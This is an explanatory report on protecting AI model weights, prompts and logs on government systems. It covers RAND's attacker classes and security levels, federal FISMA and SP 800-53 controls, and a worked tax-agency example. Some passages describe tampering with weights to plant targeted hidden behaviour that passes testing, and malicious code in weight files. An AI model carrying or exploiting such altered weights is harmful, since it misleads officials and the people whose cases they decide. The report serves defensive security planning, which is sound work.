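# Securing AI Models on Government Systems: Storage, Execution and Access

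## What has to be protected when a government runs an AI model?

An AI model that answers questions or drafts text consists of a very large set of numbers and software that does arithmetic with them. Governments run such models in commercial clouds, in their own data centres and on networks cut off from the internet. America.gov, a US portal for federal services that opened on 29 September 2026, uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to answer the public's questions, according to MeriTalk. Information security rules were developed for documents, databases and programs, but they also apply to models. To apply them, an agency has to know what on its system needs protecting, against what kind of harm, and who holds it.

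In US federal sources, "Super Intelligence" ("SI") and "artificial intelligence" ("AI") mean the same thing. The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, directs executive agencies to use the new term instead of the old one and defines it as the technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. Agencies need not revise older documents, and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on agency websites in December.

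### Weights and inference

The numbers are the model's weights, which engineers also call parameters. The developer produces them by training the model, which means running examples through it, comparing each output with the desired one, and repeatedly adjusting the numbers. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) describes weights as the numerical values a model has learned, which determine its output for a given input. Training is expensive, and the US research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The result is a set of files, and anyone who has those files and the code to run them has the model.

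The size of the files is a matter of multiplication. NVIDIA's *GPU Memory Essentials for AI Performance* gives four bytes for each parameter at 32-bit precision and two bytes at 16-bit, the usual choice for a large model. For a model with 400 billion parameters:

400 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 800 billion bytes = 800 GB

Trinity Large, a model of this size from the US company Arcee AI, has 400 billion parameters (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*). It is an open-weight model, which means that anyone may download its weights, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps them private. The weights take up 800 GB, which is a lot to send over a network but fits on a portable drive. Storing each number less precisely, in four bits, would shrink the files to about 200 GB but make the model somewhat less accurate.

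Inference means running a trained model to produce answers, and an inference server is the machine and software that do it. In *Breaking the Ice*, Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026) timed the startup of vLLM, a widely used open-source inference program. vLLM first checks which processors the machine has, then loads the tokenizer, a table for turning text into numbers and back. Next, it builds the model's empty structure from a configuration file and copies the weights from their files into the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the arithmetic. After some further preparation, the server accepts requests. Startup took about 20 seconds for a small model of three billion parameters, and across 22 models the time for loading weights rose in direct proportion to their size.

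When a prompt arrives, the server splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs them through the model's weights layer by layer to calculate a probability for each possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Meanwhile, it keeps its intermediate results for the conversation in memory. The server only reads the weights during this process, so any change to a deployed model's weights is either an authorised update or a sign that something is wrong.

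An 800 GB model does not fit on one GPU. vLLM's *Trinity-Large-Thinking*, a set-up guide for one version of Arcee's model, uses eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs by default. vLLM's catalogue page *Arcee AI* lists 955 GB for the same model at two bytes per parameter and 239 GB in four-bit form, each about a fifth more than the weights alone. According to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the server's main memory also keeps a copy of the weights after the first load. A running model is therefore in storage, probably in main memory, and split across eight GPUs and the links between them, and an agency has to protect all of these places.

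### What else is on the system

The weights are only one item on the list. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in other countries published a common inventory in 2023. NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* names models, data, prompts, software, documentation, logs and assessments as assets to identify and track. Suppose that a tax agency runs an assistant which drafts replies to taxpayers. Its system would hold:

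- the weights, 800 GB of them if the agency chose a model like Trinity Large
- the configuration and the system prompt, a standing set of instructions that goes to the model with every request and that might include the agency's rules on when to refer a case to an investigator
- the inference software, with its libraries and hardware drivers (vLLM alone had some 280,000 lines of code by version 0.10, by Kabakibo and colleagues' count)
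- the prompts and answers, where a single prompt may contain a taxpayer's whole file
- the logs, which record who asked what and when, and often the full text of both question and answer
- any data the agency used for fine-tuning, that is, for training a finished model further on its own examples.

An attacker who wants information about taxpayers would find the logs far more useful than the weights, because the logs gather in one place material that the agency otherwise keeps in separate files under separate permissions. NCSC and CISA tell operators to treat logs as sensitive data. They also say that an organisation should handle a model's output according to the sensitivity of its inputs, so a draft reply based on a confidential file is itself confidential.

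The system prompt and configuration are only a few pages of text and are easy to overlook. But anyone who can edit the system prompt can change how the assistant treats every taxpayer without touching any of the model's 400 billion weights.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security aims to keep information secret from people who should not have it (confidentiality), unaltered (integrity) and usable when needed (availability). All three aims apply to each item on the list above. For the weights, each aim can fail in a way that has no close parallel in a filing system.

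Confidentiality fails when someone copies the weights. The thief gets the product of the whole training run for almost nothing and can run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. RAND found that abusing a stolen model requires only the computing power for inference, which it put at under half a US cent per thousand tokens, and the model's architecture (the layout of its layers), which an attacker might infer from the structure of the weights. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. The loss is permanent because people who have downloaded a file can keep sharing it after the original host takes it down, a point NTIA makes about weights that developers release on purpose.

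Integrity fails when someone alters the weights. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, lists degraded performance and targeted attacks among the possible results. Degraded performance is the milder result because users may notice it. A targeted change might leave the tax assistant correct on nearly every case but make it describe one accountancy firm's returns as unremarkable. The altered file would be the same size as the original, load normally and produce fluent answers.

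A model is unavailable while a stopped server restarts and reloads the weights. *InstantInfer* (2026) lists crashes among the causes of such restarts and notes that a change of weights or configuration also forces a reload of the entire model. A loaded model produces its first word within a second, but loading can take minutes. In the tests in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, an 8-billion-parameter model of 16 GB took about 11 seconds to start when the weights were still in main memory, 138 seconds when the server had to read them afresh from a local disk, and 201 seconds from shared network storage. If the time grew in proportion to size, an 800 GB model would need nearly two hours from the local disk and about two and three-quarter hours from the shared storage. An agency that buys eight H200s will presumably buy faster storage too, so the real times should be lower, but a tax office in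 filing season cannot count on a restart taking seconds. The usual remedy is a second server with its own copy of the model, which improves availability but gives the agency one more copy to keep confidential.

### Who holds the weights

Where the weights are, and whose secret they are, depends on how the agency obtains the model. Government deployments follow three main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Where the weights are | Who operates the machines | Who loses if the weights leak |
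|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's service in a government cloud region | With the developer or its cloud provider | The cloud provider and the developer | The developer |
| Closed model installed on a government system | On the agency's machines | The agency or its contractor | The developer |
| Open-weight model run by the agency | On the agency's machines, and with anyone else who downloaded them | The agency, or a cloud provider that rents it machines | Nobody, unless the agency has changed the model |

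A government cloud region is a group of data centres that a commercial cloud company sets apart for government customers. The agency's software sends prompts to the model through an application programming interface (API), a defined channel for requests and replies. The agency never has the weights, so it can't leak or examine them. Its prompts are exposed to the operators, whom it has to trust with them. It also has to trust the developer that the model behind the interface is the one it approved.

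When a government agency runs a closed model on its own system, prompts and answers stay within the agency, which is why an intelligence service might want this arrangement. But the agency also holds the model's weights, the developer's most valuable file. The developer bears the loss if the weights leak, yet it can no longer see what happens to them. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence* notes that RAND's researchers treated such on-premises deployment as a separate setting in which weights need protection, alongside training, research, internal use and public APIs.

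An open-weight model lets an agency operate without depending on the developer. Sirovatka and colleagues say they built Trinity partly because organisations want models that they can audit, host and adapt in environments they own completely. NTIA notes that a user who runs the weights on local machines need not share any data with the developer. However, the developer cannot monitor the model's use or withdraw a faulty copy. The agency is responsible for choosing a genuine file, patching the inference software and noticing misuse. If it rents its machines from a cloud company, it must also account for that company's access to them.

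### How a model differs from a document or a program

Agencies have long experience guarding large secret files and important software. A model resembles both, but differs from them in ways that make some familiar precautions ineffective.

Encryption works well for protecting weights on a disk or in transit, but not while the model is running, because processors cannot do a model's arithmetic on encrypted numbers at any practical speed. A model that serves requests all day is therefore readable in memory all day. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that the weights and prompts could then be read by the host's operating system, the software that divides a machine among customers, another customer on the same machine, or a person with physical access. They work for Confidential.ai, whose business is preventing this with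 confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated while in use. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a different protection, describes the same exposure of weights in GPU memory and states that physical probing could recover them even from hardware with confidential computing.

The processors running a model need to read its weights, but the people using it hardly ever do. RAND observes that most uses do not require flexible read access to the full weights, so an organisation can put the weights behind interfaces that resist copying. A tax official, for example, can get an answer from the model without opening the weights file. Few secret documents can be protected this way, because people usually have to read them to use them.

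Reviewers cannot read a model's weights line by line as they can a program's source code. The 800 GB file contains 400 billion numbers, and nobody can tell from any single number whether someone has tampered with the file or what the model will do with an unusual request. NCSC and CISA advise buyers to consider this when choosing a model, since large and complex models are harder to interpret than simpler ones. Testing helps, but it covers only the questions somebody thought to ask and would probably miss a change that takes effect on one rare phrase. The files can also carry an ordinary computer attack, because some formats for weights allow program instructions that run when the server opens the file. NCSC and CISA therefore recommend that organisations scan and isolate imported weights as they would any untrusted third-party code.

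The third difference is that an agency loses record-by-record control of data once a model has been trained on it. A database can check whether a user has permission to see each record, but training discards those permissions. If a model has learned from ten thousand tax files, every user queries the same weights, and an answer may reveal some of what was in the files. Attackers can also seek this information deliberately. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, uses the term "model inversion" for an attack that works out sensitive facts about the training data by analysing a model's outputs. If the agency later deletes a taxpayer's record from the fine-tuning data, the weights it has already trained don't change.

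### When the weights themselves are secret

The same 800 GB file can therefore need very different treatment depending on its history. The tax agency, for example, has an unmodified copy of Trinity Large. A thief who spent weeks getting that file out of the building would have only what Arcee already gives away. RAND likewise says there is no longer value in securing specific copies of a model once its developer has made it public. Money spent on keeping this copy secret would be better spent protecting the logs and prompts. The agency may still prefer not to advertise which model it runs, since an attacker who knows can download the same weights and practice attacks on them for as long as they like.

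If the agency fine-tunes the model on a million tax records, or an intelligence service does so on its reports, the new file is the same size as the original and most of its numbers have barely changed, but it is no longer public and may reproduce parts of those records. How much it would reveal is hard to predict, and the agency cannot find out by reading the weights. The cautious course is to treat the file as being as sensitive as the most sensitive records used to make it, and to protect it as government rules require for those records. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and store the changes in a separate, much smaller file. In that case the smaller file is the one that has to be kept secret, and its size makes it far easier to steal than the 800 GB of original weights.

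Integrity matters equally whether the tax assistant's weights are public or secret, because officials will rely on its answers and an altered copy does the same damage in both cases. If the weights are open, the agency can compare its copy with the developer's published original, but once it fine-tunes the model, it holds the only original of the new version.

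## Who might steal or alter a model, and how strong must the defence be?

How much protection a model needs depends on who wants it and how hard they are willing to try. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in May 2024, sets out a widely cited scale of five security levels, which RAND was still using in 2026. A system at SL1 should stop amateurs, and a system at SL5 might stop a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states.

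RAND wrote the scale for frontier developers, the companies whose models match or exceed the most capable of their time, and covered only theft of the weights. A government agency also has to worry about someone altering its model, so the scale needs some adjustment first.

### How RAND built the scale

RAND based the scale mainly on interviews with 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security, six from the security industry and eight security staff at frontier AI companies. The rest were senior staff in other roles at those companies, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats.

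The researchers defined five classes of attacker by their people, time and money. They then listed attack vectors, which are the ways an attacker might reach the weights and copy them. They included a vector if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. The experts estimated each class's chance of success with each vector. Finally, the researchers assigned defensive measures to levels. As a rule, a measure against a particular vector belongs to the lowest level at which attackers have more than a 20% chance of making that vector work.

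The resulting numbers are rough. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and some gave only verbal opinions. RAND describes its scores as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a calculated average, and it disregarded estimates that known cases contradicted.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes operational capacities, or OC1 to OC5. The budgets are upper limits for a single operation.

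| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
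| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, in their highest-priority operations |

The attacker's budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. A system that can withstand an OC4 attack may therefore need much stronger defences to withstand an OC5 attack.

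Insiders have far less money and skill than a criminal gang, but they are in OC3 because they start with access that outsiders have to gain. RAND grouped the two together because a robust defence against either costs about the same, though some measures differ.

The same country can appear in both of the top classes, OC4 and OC5. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only the few operations they care about most. An agency placing itself on the scale has to judge how badly a foreign state wants its model, as well as which states are hostile.

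### What each class can do

RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Scores from 1 to 5 represent experts' estimates of an attack's chance of success. A score of 1 means up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. The table below gives the highest score that RAND published in each category.

| Category | Vectors | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
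| Running unauthorised code through software flaws | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Misusing genuine passwords and accounts | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system itself | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Going around the main security system | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Unusual routes to data or networks, such as eavesdropping | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
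| Physical access | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Attacks through suppliers | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Even amateurs have about a 50% chance of succeeding with their best vector in the first two categories, where they mostly exploit a defender's carelessness. Attacks through suppliers or bribery become realistic at OC3. OC5 attackers, at the top of the scale, have a better than 80% chance with 20 of the 38 vectors, compared with nine for OC4 and two for OC3.

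These are not the odds of losing the model. The experts imagined an average technology company with only basic protection, roughly SL1, and they counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. A complete theft usually takes several such steps. On the other hand, each score refers to one operation, and a valuable target will attract more than one. Suppose that ten groups each had a 20% chance and that their results were independent. The chance that at least one succeeded would be:

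1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.107 ≈ 0.89, or 89%

The experts agreed fairly closely about ordinary digital attacks and weaker attackers. Their views varied widely on physical access, suppliers, human intelligence and what states can do. Most agreed that nobody could be very sure about AI-specific attacks. They also agreed that insiders are a serious risk, which depends on who may use and administer a model.

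RAND concludes from the variety of the list that strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. For example, encrypting every disk does not protect a model from an administrator who takes bribes.

### The five security levels

Each level corresponds to one class of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND published a benchmark for each, meaning a list of the measures that a system at that level would need at a minimum. These are a few of them:

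| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the benchmark measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Encryption of stored weights; a log of which accounts opened them and when; login with more than a password |
| SL2 | Most of OC2 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; encryption keys in a dedicated management system; a test break-in by an outside firm |
| SL3 | OC3, including insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; approval by two people for changes to sensitive code; two independent layers of defence |
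| SL4 | Most standard OC4 operations | Hardware limits on how much data can leave; confidential computing, where available; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Plausibly, most OC5 operations | Weights on a completely isolated network or inside specialised tamper-proof hardware; protection equal to that for Top Secret information; eight independent layers |

Higher security levels require more independent layers of defence. RAND calls a layer independent if the security team believes it would hold even after every other layer had failed, and testers attack each one separately. If an attacker had an even chance of beating each layer, the chance of beating all of them would be one in four with SL3's two layers, one in 16 with SL4's four and one in 256 with SL5's eight. These odds are only an illustration, and they no longer apply if two layers share a weakness, for example because both run on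 the same operating system.

The demands on staff also increase with each level. At SL3, the security team has at least two dozen members or 5% of the organisation's staff, whichever is larger, and no more than 20 people can copy the weights. At SL4, the team has about 100 members, at least ten of them with direct experience of capable state attackers, and it can overrule developers and managers who want something more convenient. At SL5, security takes priority over keeping the system running, so staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a critical fault.

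RAND offered the benchmarks as a rough guide to what experts would expect at each level, not as a standard for auditors to check against. The experts largely accepted the lists for SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. They disagreed on basic questions about SL4 and SL5, including whether the extra measures were needed at all.

### Can any defence stop a determined state?

Some experts told RAND that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. If they are right, an agency might wonder why it should pay for anything above SL3.

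RAND judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and ordinary industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. It also considered SL5 out of reach at the time. RAND lists US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. Most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

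At the opposite extreme, a few experts thought that the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone.

A RAND security level (SL) describes how costly and how likely a successful attack is, but it doesn't guarantee protection. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard operations by leading states, while SL5 is defined more weakly, by what someone "could plausibly" claim about the system. A state that wants the weights from an SL4 system can probably still get them, but it may have to use one of the few top-priority operations it can afford. If the same weights were at SL2, a team that carries out a hundred such operations a year could steal them as part of its routine work. Most models are not worth a billion dollars to a foreign government, so a defence that makes theft very expensive will protect most of them.

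This answer seems right, but it makes the levels sound more exact than they are. States reuse their tools, and RAND points out that a government that has already paid for a way into a common product spends little on using it again, so its next attack may cost well below the budget in the definition. The probabilities are also least reliable for OC4 and OC5, where the experts disagreed most and most of the evidence is secret. The scale is fairly dependable for judging whether one system is harder to steal from than another, but much less so for estimating how likely a state is to succeed.

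### Where developers stand

Published assessments of developers' security are general and cautious. In 2024, many of RAND's experts believed that many organisations had already taken a good part of the lower-level measures. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's scale from weights to the know-how for building models, with 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. They wrote that most frontier developers might already be taking the lower-level measures and could probably start on level 3 at once. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a company works and might require government help.

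Since each of the new levels builds on the corresponding level for weights, this assessment also gives some indication of how secure weights are. It suggests that SL2 is common among the leading companies, SL3 is within reach and anything higher is rare. But the assessment is an impression based on expert opinion, not an audit of a particular company.

Suppose that a defence ministry buys a closed model and keeps its copy on an SL4 system, while the developer keeps the same weights at SL2. A spy who only wants the weights will go to the developer. RAND lists less secure copies as an attack vector, and gave both classes of state attacker a better than 80% chance of successfully exploiting them. The ministry's spending still protects its prompts, its logs and the integrity of its own copy, but adds little to the secrecy of the model.

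### The threat in 2026

RAND's scores are estimates for 2024, and attackers have since acquired much better AI tools.

At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that an AI model had broken into almost all of the United States' classified systems within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command.

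On 23 June, the Associated Press published a narrower account, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). In it, an anonymous US official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had been jointly testing the systems with the company's Mythos model. The model identified some vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

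Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* traces how social media users turned an internal test into a supposed breach of the NSA. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Senator Warner's remark in The Economist, wrote that taking it literally would be a mistake. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and he regretted leaving out such caveats.

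The official's version is safer to rely on, because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and testers who work with a system's owner do not face the obstacles that a foreign service does. Even so, finding serious flaws in such systems within hours is remarkable, and it should not be treated as unique to one company's model. The Associated Press also reported on a letter in which more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's newest models. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely good, and many of them said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits.

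RAND's classes of attacker no longer indicate quite the same abilities, because RAND defines them by people, time and money. If software can do some of the work of skilled people, an attacker with $10,000 can do things that used to take a team. In 2024, RAND gave an amateur at most a 20% chance of finding and using a flaw unknown to the software's maker, compared with 20–40% for a lone professional and 60–80% for a team of ten. The first two figures are now probably too low. There is less reason to change the estimates for bribery or physical break-ins.

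Some of the benchmark measures have aged in the same way. At SL2, an organisation has 21 days to install security updates on the systems that run its services, and at SL3 it has seven days to install critical updates. Attackers who can turn a published fix into a working attack within hours or days would have plenty of time to use it. However, defenders have the same tools, and an agency that uses a model to search its inference server for flaws may find them first.

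### When the holder is a government agency

Spies target AI companies for their models, but they were targeting foreign ministries and tax agencies for their records and messages long before those agencies had models. An intruder may already be on an agency's network when the model arrives. Someone who has spent years getting in to read diplomatic cables needs little extra effort to copy or alter a model on the same network. An agency therefore has to base its level of defence on the attackers that the whole network attracts, rather than on the model's value alone, or else separate the model from the rest of the network.

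In other respects, an agency has an easier task than a developer. Researchers at an AI company need to experiment with the weights in ways that are hard to predict, which makes strict access rules burdensome. RAND's experts argued at length over whether a developer could limit access to a few dozen people or fewer. An agency that only runs a finished model has little reason to give anybody such access. For this kind of use, RAND suggests an interface that accepts text and returns only the model's output. Governments that handle secret information also routinely use guarded rooms, vetted staff and isolated networks, which would disrupt a software company. A security team of 100 is unusual, however, and a small agency could hardly assemble one for a single model.

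The bigger difference is what the agency wants to prevent. RAND deliberately excluded integrity, but the weights of the tax assistant described earlier are public, so the danger is alteration, not theft.

A thief and a saboteur need different things. The thief has to get hundreds of gigabytes out of the building, and RAND counts on the size of the weights to make theft easier to notice and prevent. The saboteur has to get a change in, which may be small, and needs to take nothing out. Several of the measures in RAND's benchmarks are therefore of unequal use:

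- A limit on outgoing data slows down a thief but does not hinder a saboteur at all.
- Encryption of stored weights keeps a thief from reading them. By itself, it does not stop an administrator with the keys from replacing the file.
- Approval by two people helps against both, provided that it covers changes to the weights and the system prompt as well as to code.
- Regular comparison with a protected reference copy mainly helps against a saboteur. RAND recommends it at SL3 for the software that guards the weights and notes that an organisation could extend it to the integrity of the whole system.

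RAND's scores do not apply to sabotage either, because the experts estimated how far each attack would help someone steal weights. An agency can reuse the five classes of attacker, which describe resources and apply to any purpose, but it has to estimate the chances of an alteration itself.

It makes sense to choose a level of protection separately for each asset and each attacker's aim. The tax agency with an unmodified open-weight model doesn't need to keep the weights secret, but it does need to protect their integrity against at least OC3 attackers, since an accountancy firm that wanted lenient treatment for its clients could bribe an official. Its logs contain taxpayers' details, so they need strong protection against theft. An intelligence service that has fine-tuned a model on its own reports has to expect OC5 attackers who are as interested in changing the model file as in reading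 it.

The required level of protection is harder to set for a closed model on an agency's own machines, because the developer also has requirements. Under RAND's SL4 benchmark, third parties may never have access to the weights or the protected system around them. Taken literally, this would stop an SL4 developer from giving its weights to any customer, including a government. The developer and the agency would have to treat the agency's server room as part of the developer's protected system, or use sealed hardware that runs the model without ever releasing the weights, which RAND wanted industry to develop.

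Some of RAND's benchmarks refer to US government requirements, which gives an agency a starting point. SL3 includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, the rules for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. SL4 includes controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the federal programme for approving cloud services. SL5 includes protection equivalent to that for Top Secret information in special compartments. Each of these requirements is only one of dozens of measures at its level, so a cloud service with FedRAMP High approval could still lack the hardware limits, the four independent layers and the large security team that RAND expects at SL4.

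## Which security rules already cover a model on a government system?

RAND's levels are advice, but US federal agencies also have binding security rules, most of them older than the language models that agencies now run. These rules cover models because they apply to nearly every government computer system.

### From the law to a list of controls

The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA), which Congress revised and renamed in 2014, makes each agency responsible for protecting its information and systems, including systems that contractors run for it. The act gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) the job of writing the standards. Four sets of documents turn the law into daily work:

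- FIPS 199, NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), is the method for rating how much harm a security failure would do.
- FIPS 200 turns those ratings into a single impact level for the system and makes a minimum set of controls mandatory.
- SP 800-53 is the catalogue of controls. Its companion SP 800-53B, NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, sorts them into baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems.
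- SP 800-37 describes the Risk Management Framework, the order in which an agency does all this.

The security rules for government systems make no exception for AI. NIST defines an information system as a set of resources organised to collect, process, store or share information, and a server that uses a model to answer questions fits that definition.

Under FIPS 199, impact is low if a failure would have a limited adverse effect on the agency or on individuals, moderate if the effect would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. For individuals, high means loss of life or life-threatening injury. An agency rates confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, and then FIPS 200 applies the "high-water mark":

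system impact level = the highest of (confidentiality, integrity, availability)

A system with two low ratings and one moderate rating is a moderate-impact system and gets the moderate baseline. NIST justifies this rule by saying that the three aims depend on one another, so a failure in one usually affects the others.

myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, an unofficial copy of the catalogue, lists 370 controls in the baseline for high-impact systems. Each control has a code. For example, AC-6 is the sixth control in the access control family, and SC-7(10) is the tenth enhancement, or optional addition, to SC-7, the boundary protection control.

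An agency may adapt its baseline by adding, adjusting or removing controls, which NIST calls tailoring. It has to account for every control and write down its reasons for leaving any out. Additions matter more for a valuable model because NIST did not design the baselines for organisations with insider threats, classified information or advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers who stay inside a network for a long time). An agency in any of these situations will probably need more controls. On RAND's scale, insiders belong to OC3 and most state groups to OC4 or OC5, so a baseline without additions is aimed at roughly the two weakest classes of attacker.

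### Categorising a staff assistant

The Risk Management Framework has seven steps: prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor. Suppose the tax agency starts by downloading Trinity Large, the open-weight model described earlier, and running it on its own servers to answer staff questions about leave, travel and internal forms.

To prepare, the agency names a system owner and an authorising official, lists the kinds of information the system will hold, and draws the system's boundary. The boundary should include the inference server, the weights, the system prompt and the logs, because the security plan covers only what is inside the boundary. The system can inherit "common controls" that many systems share, such as the data centre's guards and the agency-wide login system, so the agency doesn't have to build everything anew.

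The agency then rates each kind of information:

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, as downloaded | Not applicable | Low | Low |
| System prompt and configuration | Low | Low | Low |
| Questions, answers and logs | Low | Low | Low |
| Whole system | Low | Low | Low |

"Not applicable" exists for information that is already public, and only for confidentiality. FIPS 199 does not allow it for a whole system, because every system has some data, such as its passwords, that it must protect in order to work. The agency takes the highest rating in each column and writes the system's category like this:

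{(confidentiality, low), (integrity, low), (availability, low)}

Two of these ratings are debatable. The low integrity rating is reasonable as long as an altered model could only give wrong answers about travel allowances, which staff can check elsewhere. The low confidentiality rating depends on what officials enter. If one pastes a taxpayer's file into a question, the server and its logs hold tax data, regardless of the security plan. The agency can forbid this and try to block it, but rating the system moderate from the start would be safer.

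### Ten controls as they read for a model

If the agency keeps the low rating, it selects the low baseline of SP 800-53 controls. These controls were written for systems in general, so someone has to work out what each one means for a model. NIST (2026) has begun doing this in a draft overlay for AI that makes predictions. The table covers ten controls that matter for a language model.

| Control | What it means for a model | Baselines |
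|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | The inference program can read the weights, while staff can only send questions. Training and inference use separate accounts. | Moderate, high |
| AU-2, event logging | The agency records who queries the model, opens the weights file or edits the system prompt. | Low, moderate, high |
| CM-2, baseline configuration | The agency keeps a record of the approved versions of the weights, inference software, libraries, drivers and system prompt. | Low, moderate, high |
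| CM-4, impact analyses | Before changing a library or setting, staff check whether it would alter the model's answers. | Low, moderate, high |
| SC-4, information in shared system resources | One user's conversation does not stay in memory where another user could reach it. | Moderate, high |
| SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration | The agency stops the weights from leaving its network, and tests this by trying to get data out. | None |
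| SC-28, protection of information at rest | The agency protects weights, logs and training data in storage, usually by encrypting them. | Moderate, high |
| SI-2, flaw remediation | Staff install fixes for the inference software. A fault in the weights themselves needs new weights. | Low, moderate, high |
| SI-7, software, firmware and information integrity | The agency checks the weights for unauthorised changes. | Moderate, high |
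| SR-4, provenance | The agency records where the weights came from and who has handled them since. | None |

SC-7(10) directly addresses the theft of weights, but neither the moderate nor the high baseline includes it. According to myctrl.tools' *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration*, which reproduces the control, an organisation must prevent exfiltration and run tests at an interval it chooses. The suggested techniques include monitoring for unusual traffic volumes, which is well suited to detecting the transfer of an 800 GB file.

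The moderate baseline contains partial substitutes. SC-7(5) requires agencies to block network traffic they haven't specifically allowed, and SI-4(4) requires them to monitor incoming and outgoing communications. Both make theft harder, but an agency can satisfy the whole baseline without testing whether a large file can be smuggled out of its network. NIST's draft overlay proposes adding SC-7(10) for AI systems.

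The absence of SR-4 matters more at this stage, when the agency has just downloaded public weights from the internet. The low baseline also omits SI-7, so the agency could follow every rule for a low-impact system and still run a file that someone had altered before or after the download. Adding both controls would take little work for a single model and would make sense even though the system's rating does not require them.

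### Authorization to operate

After staff put the controls in place, an assessor tests them. For AC-6, the assessor might log in with an ordinary staff account, try to open the weights file and check whether the log recorded the attempt.

The authorising official receives the security plan, the assessor's findings and a list of weaknesses the agency has not yet fixed. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the official signs an authorization to operate (ATO). The official can refuse, or attach conditions such as a ban on entering taxpayers' details. For a model, the remaining risk always includes possible hidden behaviour in the weights, because no assessor can rule it out.

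Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs. The agency watches for new flaws, periodically rechecks some of its controls, and decides whether any change is large enough to need a new assessment.

### What fine-tuning changes

Six months later, the agency fine-tunes the model on a million tax records so that staff can ask it how to handle taxpayers' cases. The servers and the inference software stay the same, so a routine inventory would show very little difference, but the ratings have changed:

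| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned weights | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Tax records used for training | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| System prompt and configuration | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Questions, answers and logs | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Whole system | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

The new category is:

{(confidentiality, moderate), (integrity, moderate), (availability, low)}

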